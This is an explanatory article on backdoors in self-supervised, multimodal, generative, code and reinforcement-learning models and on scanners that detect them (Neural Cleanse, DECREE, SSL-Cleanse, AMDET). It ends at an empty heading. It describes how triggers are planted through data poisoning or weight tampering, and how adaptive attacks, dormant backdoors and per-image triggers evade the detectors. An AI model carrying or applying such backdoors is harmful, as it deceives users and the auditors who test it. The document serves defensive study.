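# Backdoor defenses for self-supervised, multimodal and generative models

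## What is a backdoor, and which models are at issue?

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers, and researchers have since extended it to models that produce vectors, sentences, pictures, program code and actions.

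A backdoor is easiest to picture in a classifier. Suppose a company buys a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, including "cat" and "truck", and the seller has trained it to label any image with a small white patch in one corner as "truck". The network labels a photograph of a cat as "cat", but if the patch is added to the same photograph, it labels it as "truck". The patch is the trigger. The label "truck" is the target, a term that covers whatever the attacker wants the triggered model to produce.

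Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a tester pastes the patch onto 1,000 photographs of things other than trucks and the network labels 970 of them "truck", the ASR is 97%. The tester leaves out real trucks because a network without a backdoor would label them "truck" anyway. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants both numbers to be high. Clean accuracy matters because a buyer will normally test a new model on held-out photographs. These do not contain the patch, so the test measures only clean accuracy and the backdoored network passes.

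Gu and colleagues also allowed for an untargeted version, in which any wrong answer will do, and they distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a weakness in a model that was trained without tampering. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and chooses what triggers it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, mentions that researchers have used triggers other than patches, including sunglasses, earrings and natural-looking reflections. Some papers say "Trojan" instead of "backdoor".

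### Models that produce embeddings

A classifier assigns each input a label from a short list, and the best-known defenses search that list for the attacker's target label. Most of the models discussed below have no such list.

An image encoder takes in an image and puts out an embedding, a vector of numbers that other systems use in place of the image. A hospital could train a small classifier on the embeddings of a few hundred labeled scans without ever training a large network itself. Developers usually build encoders by self-supervised learning, which means training on data without human labels. A common form of it is contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes the others apart. "Together" here generally refers to cosine similarity:

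$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are vectors, $u^\top v$ is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and $\|u\|$ and $\|v\|$ are their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The standard example of contrastive training on images alone is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from simple parts. The procedure takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a second vector $z$. Two views of one image form a positive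 pair. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N}\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors of the two matching views, and $k$ runs over all the views in the batch. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}$ equals 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, which leaves out the comparison of $z_i$ with itself. The logarithm is natural, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when $z_i$ is much more similar to its partner than to anything else in the batch. The full loss covers every positive pair, in both orders. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

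A low temperature magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose two images give four views, and view $i$ has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two. With $\tau=0.5$, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. With $\tau=0.1$, the fraction is above 0.999 and the loss is close to zero. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, but recent papers usually call it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

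That formula contains no class label, so the target of a backdoored encoder is an embedding or a region of the embedding space. For example, the encoder may map images with the trigger to the region where it maps trucks. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) presents an attack based on this principle, in which classifiers that honest customers later build on the encoder inherit the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) also describes the whole family of attacks as manipulation of the geometry of the embeddings.

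CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that share an embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N^2$ image-caption combinations, of which $N$ are real and $N^2-N$ are mismatched. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, but CLIP averages it over two tasks, matching each image to its caption and each caption to its image. CLIP also learns its temperature during training. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every step compared the real pairs with more than a billion mismatched ones.

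CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so it can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and gives the image the label whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The user chooses the classes after the model is trained and can change them at any time.

### Models that generate or act

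A multimodal language model takes in images and text and produces text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and all the text so far, and picks one. In training, developers adjust it to give high probability to the actual next token. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna through a single matrix. The matrix converts image features into vectors of the kind that Vicuna uses for words. LLaVA's developers first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the matrix and the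 language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so if someone had tampered with it beforehand, neither stage would have changed its weights.

A diffusion model takes in random noise and puts out an image. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained theirs by spoiling images and having a network work out the damage. Training picks an image $x_0$, a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and some Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

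$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is nearly pure noise at late steps. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts $\epsilon$; its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image remains. Some newer generators instead learn a velocity that carries a sample along a smooth path from noise to image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two descriptions are closely related. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) built the first backdoored diffusion model in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. It generates ordinary pictures from ordinary noise and the attacker's picture when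 the noise contains the trigger.

A text-to-image model is a diffusion model that also takes a prompt as input. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design underlying the widely used Stable Diffusion. The model denoises a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. A text encoder, which Stable Diffusion typically takes pretrained from CLIP (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023), turns the prompt into one vector per token. The prompt then influences the image through cross-attention. At each step, the network compares every region of the unfinished image with every token of the prompt, and the resulting scores determine how much each token contributes to each region. The scores for one token, arranged by image region, form its cross-attention map. The model is trained on the same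 noise-prediction task, using images with captions.

A code model is a language model trained on text that includes a lot of source code. It takes an unfinished program or a request in English and generates code token by token. The usual worry is a backdoor whose target output looks like normal code. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a code assistant made to suggest insecure code.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives observations, such as a game screen or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses actions using a function called its policy. It learns from the rewards that follow its actions, rather than from being told the correct ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one game, or one drive). A backdoored policy behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the harm may come only many steps later.

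The table sets out the usual forms of trigger and target for each model.

| Model | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Pattern in the image | A label |
| Image encoder | Pattern in the image | An embedding |
| CLIP | Pattern in the image, or words in the text | An embedding close to the attacker's caption or image |
| Multimodal language model | Pattern in the image, words in the prompt, or both | A piece of text |
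| Diffusion model | Pattern in the starting noise | An image |
| Text-to-image model | Word, character or phrase in the prompt | An image, or an object or style within it |
| Code model | Code fragment, comment or phrase | A piece of code |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Pattern in the observation, or an event | An action, or a run of bad ones |

### How a backdoor gets in

Data poisoning lets an attacker plant a backdoor without access to the model. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and the victim trains on them. To poison the truck classifier, the attacker pastes the patch onto some of the training photographs and changes their labels to "truck". CLIP learns from captions instead of labels, so the attacker puts images with the patch on the web next to captions about trucks. Developers who collect data on that scale cannot verify all of it. Some datasets are published as lists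 of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can cheaply buy a lapsed domain and change what its addresses serve.

The attacker can instead release a tampered model. An attacker who controls the training, or gets hold of the finished weights, can do much more than add examples. Jia and colleagues consider two such attackers. One is a dishonest provider who trains an encoder and offers it to customers. The other is a third party who downloads somebody else's clean encoder, inserts a backdoor and republishes the result, for instance on GitHub. Attacks on image generators vary widely. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, describes one attack that only mislabels part of the training set, another that changes the noising process, and a third that edits a trained model's weights directly.

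How the attacker inserts the backdoor matters for defense. An attacker who can only poison data has to rely on the victim's training procedure to implant the backdoor, while one who releases a trained model can optimize it to pass any test the user is likely to run.

### Where a defender can act

A data-level defense screens the training examples before or during training, to remove the poisoned ones or keep the model from learning them. The defender needs access to the training set, and must also control the training run to protect the model.

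A model-level defense checks the finished model for a backdoor or tries to repair it. Many such defenses need white-box access, where the defender can read the model's weights and internal activity. Some work with black-box access, where the defender can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Either way, the defender often needs some clean data, though far less than it took to train the model.

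An input-level defense checks individual inputs at run time and can reject or clean them before the model's answer has any effect, but it does not remove the backdoor from the model. It must run between the user and the model, and the kind of access it needs depends on the method.

The buyer of a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, because they receive only a file of weights. Radford and colleagues, for example, released CLIP's code and weights but not its 400 million image-caption pairs, which would take a person almost 13 years to view at one pair per second without a break. Even a complete, clean dataset would not show that the model is safe, because somebody could have altered the weights after training. The republished encoder, for instance, has clean training data.

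Detectors at all three points usually give a score instead of a yes or no, and papers summarize how good the scores are with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For an input-level detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the defender's alarm threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. Suppose a service receives a million clean inputs and 100 triggered ones, and its detector flags every triggered input and 1% of the clean ones. Its AUROC is at least 0.99, but it raises about 10,000 false alarms along with the 100 correct ones.

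An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must evade. If a defense flags models whose triggered embeddings cluster too tightly, for example, the attacker can add a penalty for tight clusters to the training loss and produce a backdoor that the defense misses. Good results against attacks that predate a defense are therefore weak evidence that it will stop an adaptive one. Kuniyilh and Machacy judge that existing defenses for contrastive models often fail against adaptive attacks.

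## Why do defenses for image classifiers not carry over?

The best-known backdoor scanners find, for each of a classifier's labels, the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image. Making a clean classifier label every photograph "truck" takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh whatever the photograph shows. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for that label, a small patch such as a white square is enough, so an unusually small patch points to the attacker's label. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a procedure in *Neural Cleanse*.

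### The classifier recipe

Neural Cleanse searches for the patch by trigger inversion, which means using optimization to find an input pattern that produces backdoor behavior. It describes a candidate patch with a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colors, and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping the patch on an image $x$ gives

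$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its color channel. For a label $y_t$, gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize, over a set of clean images,

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier labels the stamped image $y_t$. The term $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ balances the loss against the mask's size, and the procedure adjusts it so that the classifier labels more than 99% of the stamped images $y_t$.

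The defender repeats the search for every label and looks for an outlier among the patch sizes. A label's anomaly index is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. Suppose the patches for a ten-class model cover 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 15, so the label with the 20-pixel patch has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 15), or about 3.6. No other label has an index above 1.2.

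Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. In the four models that the team had poisoned, the recovered patch was in the same place as the real trigger.

The recipe depends on several things that a classifier usually provides:

- **A finite list of labels.** Each label needs its own search. At 14.6 seconds per label, a face recognizer with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours.
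- **A target on that list.** Most of the other labels also have to be clean, or the target will not stand out.
- **An output that is right or wrong.** The search needs a number for how far each stamped image is from the label under test.
- **Clean labeled data.** The defender needs images to stamp, and correct labels to check the model against.

Neural Cleanse fails even on some classifiers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tested it on "all-to-all" backdoors, which move every image to the next class instead of to one target. No label stands out in that case, and the AUROC was 0.51 on handwritten digits and 0.52 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also marked the method as inapplicable to their two-class tasks. It can't single out a label there because two patch sizes are always equally far from their median,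 which gives both labels an index of 0.67.

Neural Cleanse also misses large triggers. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that on CIFAR-10 classifiers, it caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. With a 6% trigger, cutting the number of clean images available to it from 50,000 to ten lowered the detection rate from about 67% to 20%. The search also sometimes settled on a natural feature of a class, such as something that looked like an antler for "deer".

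The backdoor scanner ABS raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether one label's score rises sharply for every test image. If so, it tries to construct a trigger that excites that neuron, and it scores the model by the share of images that this trigger flips to the label. ABS still depends on class labels, although it needs only one image for each.

### A backdoor that later classifiers inherit

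The attacker of an encoder has no label to target either. In BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues used a reference image instead. To attack future truck classifiers, the attacker takes a photograph of a truck from the internet and fine-tunes a clean encoder until images with the trigger get almost the same embedding as that photograph. Two other loss terms keep the embeddings of the truck photograph and of ordinary clean images close to their original values.

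A customer then trains a classifier on the embeddings of clean, correctly labeled images. The classifier learns to label the region around the reference photograph "truck", and the encoder already puts triggered images there. The customer's data and training run are both sound. Jia and colleagues backdoored an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and built a classifier on it for STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. The ASR was 99.73%, compared with 10.38% for the same trigger with a clean encoder. Clean accuracy was 76.18%, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder.

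The attacker still controls only the embedding. Carlini and Terzis (2021) write in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that the attacker can only hope a later classifier will misclassify that embedding as intended. Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they used each of two other truck photographs as the reference. The attack success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%, because the classifier did not recognize those photographs as trucks. Using all three photographs together brought the rate back to 99.24%.

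They then tried existing defenses on the downstream classifiers that customers build on the encoder. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices of 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house-number digits and 1.25 for STL-10. All three are below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor, even though the attacker's target class was one of the classifier's classes each time.

MNTD, a method by Xu and colleagues, learns to detect backdoored models from examples instead of searching for a trigger. The defender trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some backdoored, and feeds them all the same few inputs. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs, and the same training run tunes the inputs to make this easier. Jia and colleagues trained 200 shadow classifiers of each kind and tested the meta-classifier on 20 downstream classifiers, half of them backdoored.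 Its average accuracy was 50%, which is chance. They suspect it failed because nobody had tampered with the training of the downstream classifiers.

PatchGuard, the last of the three, guarantees a minimum accuracy for any patch up to a given size that an attacker puts on the image. The guaranteed accuracy was zero on all three tasks, although PatchGuard did reduce the ASR to between 46% and 60%. Jia and colleagues think the guarantee is too pessimistic for backdoors because it allows for a different patch on every image, while a backdoor uses the same patch throughout.

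### One encoder, three classifiers

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the target class is not on the customer's list. They used one backdoored encoder, trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, the house-number dataset. They built three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

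| Classifier's task | Target class on the list? | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Objects (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners detected the backdoor in the digit classifier but missed it in the other two. A company that scanned only its traffic-sign classifier would have approved the encoder, and another team could have built a backdoored digit classifier on it. To be safe, a defender would have to guess the attacker's target task, find data for it and train a classifier, which took Feng and colleagues about an hour per encoder.

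This result comes from one encoder, and it is a little puzzling. If all triggered images have nearly the same embedding, a traffic-sign classifier should give nearly all of them the same label, and Neural Cleanse should flag that label as a target. Feng and colleagues report no attack success rate for the two classifiers without the target class, so it is unclear whether the scanners missed such a label or the triggered images were spread over several labels.

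The two groups also got different results when the target class was present. Both attacked CIFAR-10 encoders with a "one" from SVHN as the target, but Jia and colleagues got a Neural Cleanse score of 1.34, while Feng and colleagues got 2.18. In another test with the same kind of target, Feng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed to detect only one encoder. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the search's result can depend on its random starting point. On one backdoored classifier, Liu and colleagues saw the search produce something close to the trigger 60% of the time and something like an airplane wing the other 40%.

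Zero-shot classification makes things worse for the scanners, because there is no trained classifier to scan, only captions that the user can change.

Once somebody fixes the captions, though, they serve as a list of labels, and a defender can again search for a trigger for each one. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP models that an outside provider has adapted to a customer's classes. Even with a list of classes, an adapted version of Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. Jindal and colleagues point out that a search for small patches pushes a few pixels to extreme values, so it cannot reconstruct a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Their search allows for such patterns and reached 0.973. The 50 candidate classes in their tests always included the attacker's target, so it is not known how well the search works when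 the target is missing.

### The cost of learning from examples

MNTD does not rely on labels, so it could in principle work on encoders directly. The obstacle is the number of models it needs. By default, Xu and colleagues train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones. For a digit classifier, each model takes about 12 seconds to train, and the whole set takes about 14 hours. Feng and colleagues put the time for one backdoored encoder at 48 hours. At that rate, training the 2,048 backdoored encoders alone would take more than 11 years on one machine. Carlini and Terzis give about 100 GPU-hours for training a CLIP model on 3 million image-caption pairs, less than 1% of the number OpenAI used.

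This is close to a worst case. Xu and colleagues already got good results with 128 models of each kind, and a defender can make backdoored encoders with less compute by fine-tuning clean ones, as BadEncoder does. Accuracy looks like the bigger problem. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow encoders by fine-tuning, and their meta-classifiers averaged 52% accuracy on new encoders. They tested only six new encoders, though, and accept that more shadow encoders might help.

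### What to look for when there is no label

Encoders have no target label, but a defense can look for a geometric pattern in their embeddings instead. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of a CLIP model's training data and found that the embeddings of any two images with the trigger then had a cosine similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. Images with the trigger therefore cluster in a dense region of the embedding space. Feng and colleagues built a scanner, DECREE, that searches for such a region without using labels.

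Almost none of the method used for image classifiers applies to diffusion models. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elijah* that the defender has no labels to flip and no patch sizes to compare across labels, and cannot compute an attack success rate (ASR) without knowing the attacker's target image. They instead use a shift in the noise distribution. Noise with the trigger has a different average from ordinary noise, and the backdoor works by preserving that shift from one denoising step to the next. Data is less of a problem, since the defender can generate as much clean noise as the search for the trigger needs.

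A text-to-image model has no list of possible targets either, but the defender can check how much each part of the prompt affects the image. Normally most of the words do. If a trigger forces one fixed image, the other words lose their influence. This sign is probably weaker when the attacker changes only the style, because the rest of the prompt still affects the image.

A code model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary, but the attacker's target is a sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, too many to search exhaustively. It is also hard to score the output as right or wrong, since insecure code can still run and do what the user asked for. Multimodal language models have the same difficulty with open-ended text. Searching for the trigger is harder too, because gradient descent relies on small changes, which are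 possible for pixel values but not for words. Defenders can instead look for unnatural tokens, meaning pieces of code or text that are improbable in context.

Testing a reinforcement-learning agent's actions one by one, as a defender might test a classifier's labels, would reveal little even if the agent has only a few actions, such as the buttons on a game controller. Whether braking is right, for example, depends on the situation, and a good policy will use most of its actions at some point. The damage may also come from a sequence of actions that each look reasonable. However, the defender can measure the agent's return, and a pattern or event that makes it collapse is suspicious.

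| Model | What gets in the way of the label search | What stands in for the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, or CLIP with no fixed classes | There are no labels to go through | A dense region of embeddings |
| CLIP with a fixed class list | The target may be missing from the list | A class on the list, as in a classifier |
| Diffusion model | There are no labels, and the target image is unknown | A shift in the noise distribution |
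| Text-to-image model | Any image, object or style can be the target | A collapse of the prompt's influence on the image |
| Code model | There are too many possible outputs, and bad code can look normal | Unnatural tokens |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | An action is right or wrong only in context | A loss of return |

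## Can an encoder be scanned for a backdoor without labels?

An encoder can be scanned for a backdoor without labels, at least when the trigger is a fixed patch. DECREE, the scanner by Feng and colleagues, searches for a small patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding. Later scanners handle subtler poisoning, triggers made of words, and CLIP models that a provider has adapted to a list of classes.

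### One patch for the whole encoder

Feng and colleagues first measured how much a trigger changes an encoder's embeddings, using the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for a patch that produces the same jump. It describes the patch as Neural Cleanse does, with a mask $m$ that marks the replaced pixels and a pattern $t$. (Feng and colleagues' own formula marks the pixels that stay instead. Minimizing that mask would favor a patch covering the whole image.) The search stamps the patch on a batch of $N$ images and compares every embedding with every other:

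$$\mathcal{L}(m,t)=-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $x'_p$ is image $p$ with the patch. The loss is −1 when all the stamped images have embeddings that point the same way. DECREE looks for the smallest mask that gets close to this:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}(m,t)<-0.99$$

The stamped images only have to resemble one another, not any particular target, so a single search covers the whole encoder. DECREE then divides the mask's size by the largest possible size to get the share of the image that the patch replaces, and flags the encoder if this share is below 0.1.

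Suppose a batch has three images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the embeddings have only two dimensions, so that cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Without a patch, the arrows point at 0°, 60° and 90°. The nine pairs, three of which compare an image with itself, have an average similarity of 0.64. The search then tries smaller and smaller patches:

| Pixels replaced | Directions of the stamped embeddings | Average similarity | Above 0.99? |
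|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50°, 52°, 55° | 0.999 | Yes |
| 40 | 48°, 52°, 60° | 0.992 | Yes |
| 30 | 40°, 52°, 70° | 0.954 | No |

The smallest patch that works replaces 40 of the 1,024 pixels, a share of 0.039, so DECREE flags the encoder. If the smallest patch for a clean encoder replaced 300 pixels, the share would be 0.29 and the encoder would pass.

The patch DECREE recovers is often smaller than the attacker's trigger. When the trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image, the recovered patch covered 3.7% on average. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns only part of the trigger. The scan took 15 to 20 seconds on CIFAR-10 encoders. It worked about as well with 50 images as with 1,000, and also worked with images from a different dataset.

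They tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 of them clean:

| Type of attack | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, target is an image | 261 of 261 | 2 of 87 |
| CLIP, target is an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, target is a caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The AUROC over all the encoders was 0.998. The three misses may have occurred because an attacker who targets a caption uses many versions of it, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a blurry photo of a truck", so the triggered images cluster less tightly. These results are for strong backdoors, however. For the attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%.

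### What DECREE misses

DECREE assumes a patch-like trigger that is the same on every image and works on images of every class. It missed two attacks that poison unlabeled training data, with a patch share of about 0.23 for each. One, CTRL, spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The other, usually called SSL-Backdoor, pastes a patch onto training images of a single category (*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). Feng and colleagues attribute the second miss to the weakness of the attack, which had an ASR below 10% in their test. But the attack is not always that weak, since Zheng, Xue and colleagues got an ASR between 32% and 48% with it in *SSL-Cleanse* (2023).

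Feng and colleagues also tried a trigger that warps the whole image and one that differs from image to image. Both had an ASR of about 10%, and the team concluded that such triggers hardly work on encoders. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) later contradicted that conclusion by training a generator that makes a separate, nearly invisible trigger for each image. The attack had an ASR of at least 93% in every test, and DECREE's shares stayed at 0.15 or more, above its threshold.

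*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) built encoders whose backdoor stays dormant until a customer fine-tunes the whole model on clean data. DECREE flagged none of the five dormant models and none of the five fine-tuned ones, although the fine-tuned models had an attack success rate of 87%. The dormant models probably have no dense region to find, and the trigger is a faint pattern rather than a compact patch.

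For their adaptive test, Feng and colleagues added a term to the attacker's training loss that penalizes similar embeddings among triggered images. They trained ten encoders at each penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | ASR | Share of image in DECREE's patch | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

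They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE while keeping a high ASR. But a backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous, and linear interpolation between the second and third rows crosses the threshold at an ASR of about 87%.

### Clusters in place of labels

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL are hard for DECREE to detect because the attacker puts the trigger only on images of the target category, say airplanes. The patch looks much the same in both views of an image, so the encoder can match the views by detecting the patch, and it learns the patch as a feature of airplanes. It never learns to map other images with the patch, such as ships, to one exact point, so they move toward the airplanes but don't reliably end up close together.

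Zheng and colleagues therefore went back to searching for a trigger for each class. Their scanner, SSL-Cleanse, embeds a sample of unlabeled images, groups the embeddings into clusters, and treats each cluster as a class.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the number of clusters. SSL-Cleanse tries many values and gives each a silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. It then picks the value where the curve of scores bends most. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, noise in the curve made this rule give 20 clusters. When Zheng and colleagues averaged neighboring scores first, the rule gave 100, and detection accuracy rose by 30 points to 80%.

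For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse then searches for triggers that give images from other clusters embeddings like those in that cluster. It runs the search twice, once for the trigger with the smallest area and once for the trigger with the smallest total change in pixel values, which is meant to catch faint patterns like CTRL's. It flags a cluster as a likely target if its trigger is unusually small by either measure, using the same anomaly index and threshold of 2 as Neural Cleanse.

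Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, and it classified 81.3% of them correctly. In each group of 50 clean and 50 backdoored encoders, it detected between 31 and 46 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged between four and eight of the clean ones. They report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on these attacks, so the clusters help. But because SSL-Cleanse flags 8% to 16% of clean encoders, a flag alone doesn't prove that an encoder is backdoored. The method also needs a fair amount of data. On CIFAR-10, cutting the sample from 10% of the training set to 5% lowered accuracy from 80% to 71%.

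SSL-Cleanse also uses the recovered triggers to repair the encoder. It trains a copy of the encoder to give an image with the trigger the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean version. Half of the training images carry a recovered trigger. The repair reduced the ASR from between 32% and 82% to below 2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Triggers made of words

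CLIP's text encoder can also have a backdoor, triggered by a word, a few characters or a sentence. The defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, and there are too many possible word sequences to try them all. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner that avoids searching through words by relying on a side effect of the backdoor.

A text encoder produces one vector for each token of a prompt. These vectors normally differ, but a trigger in the prompt makes them similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. This happens because of self-attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the tokens up to that point. In a backdoored encoder, most of the weight goes to the trigger, so every later token takes in mainly the same information.

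Attention to a single token can't be the whole explanation, because in ordinary prompts most of the attention also goes to one token, the marker that opens the text. The proof in *Assimilation Matters* therefore assumes that the opening marker has little content to pass on, while a trigger has about as much as any other word. Suppose a token gives 90% of its attention to one other token and 10% to ordinary words whose content has size 1. If the favored token is an opening marker with content of size 0.1, it contributes 0.09 and the words contribute 0.10, so the words still affect the result. If it is a trigger with content of size 1, it contributes 0.90, nine times as much as the words.

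AMDET looks for something that causes this effect. It inserts a free vector after the opening marker in each of 4,000 prompts and adjusts the vector by gradient descent. The vector doesn't have to correspond to any real word, so small changes are possible. The loss rewards three things:

- the tokens of each prompt become alike;
- the prompt's embedding moves away from what it was without the vector;
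- the suspect encoder's output differs from that of a trusted model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, on the same input.

Without the trusted model, AMDET caught no backdoored models, so the method is limited to encoders fine-tuned from a known, clean original.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran AMDET on 3,600 CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP text encoders, half of them backdoored. On average, 91.9% of the models it flagged had a backdoor (its precision), and it flagged 88.9% of the models that had one (its recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 89.9%. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

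In AMDET's adaptive test, the attacker added a penalty for similar token vectors during training. At the highest penalty weight tested, 1, the ASR was 97.5% and AMDET still caught 97.1% of the models, almost the same as without the penalty. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the test didn't try higher weights and the attacker didn't try to fool the check described next, which AMDET's decision also depends on.

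### Natural backdoors in CLIP

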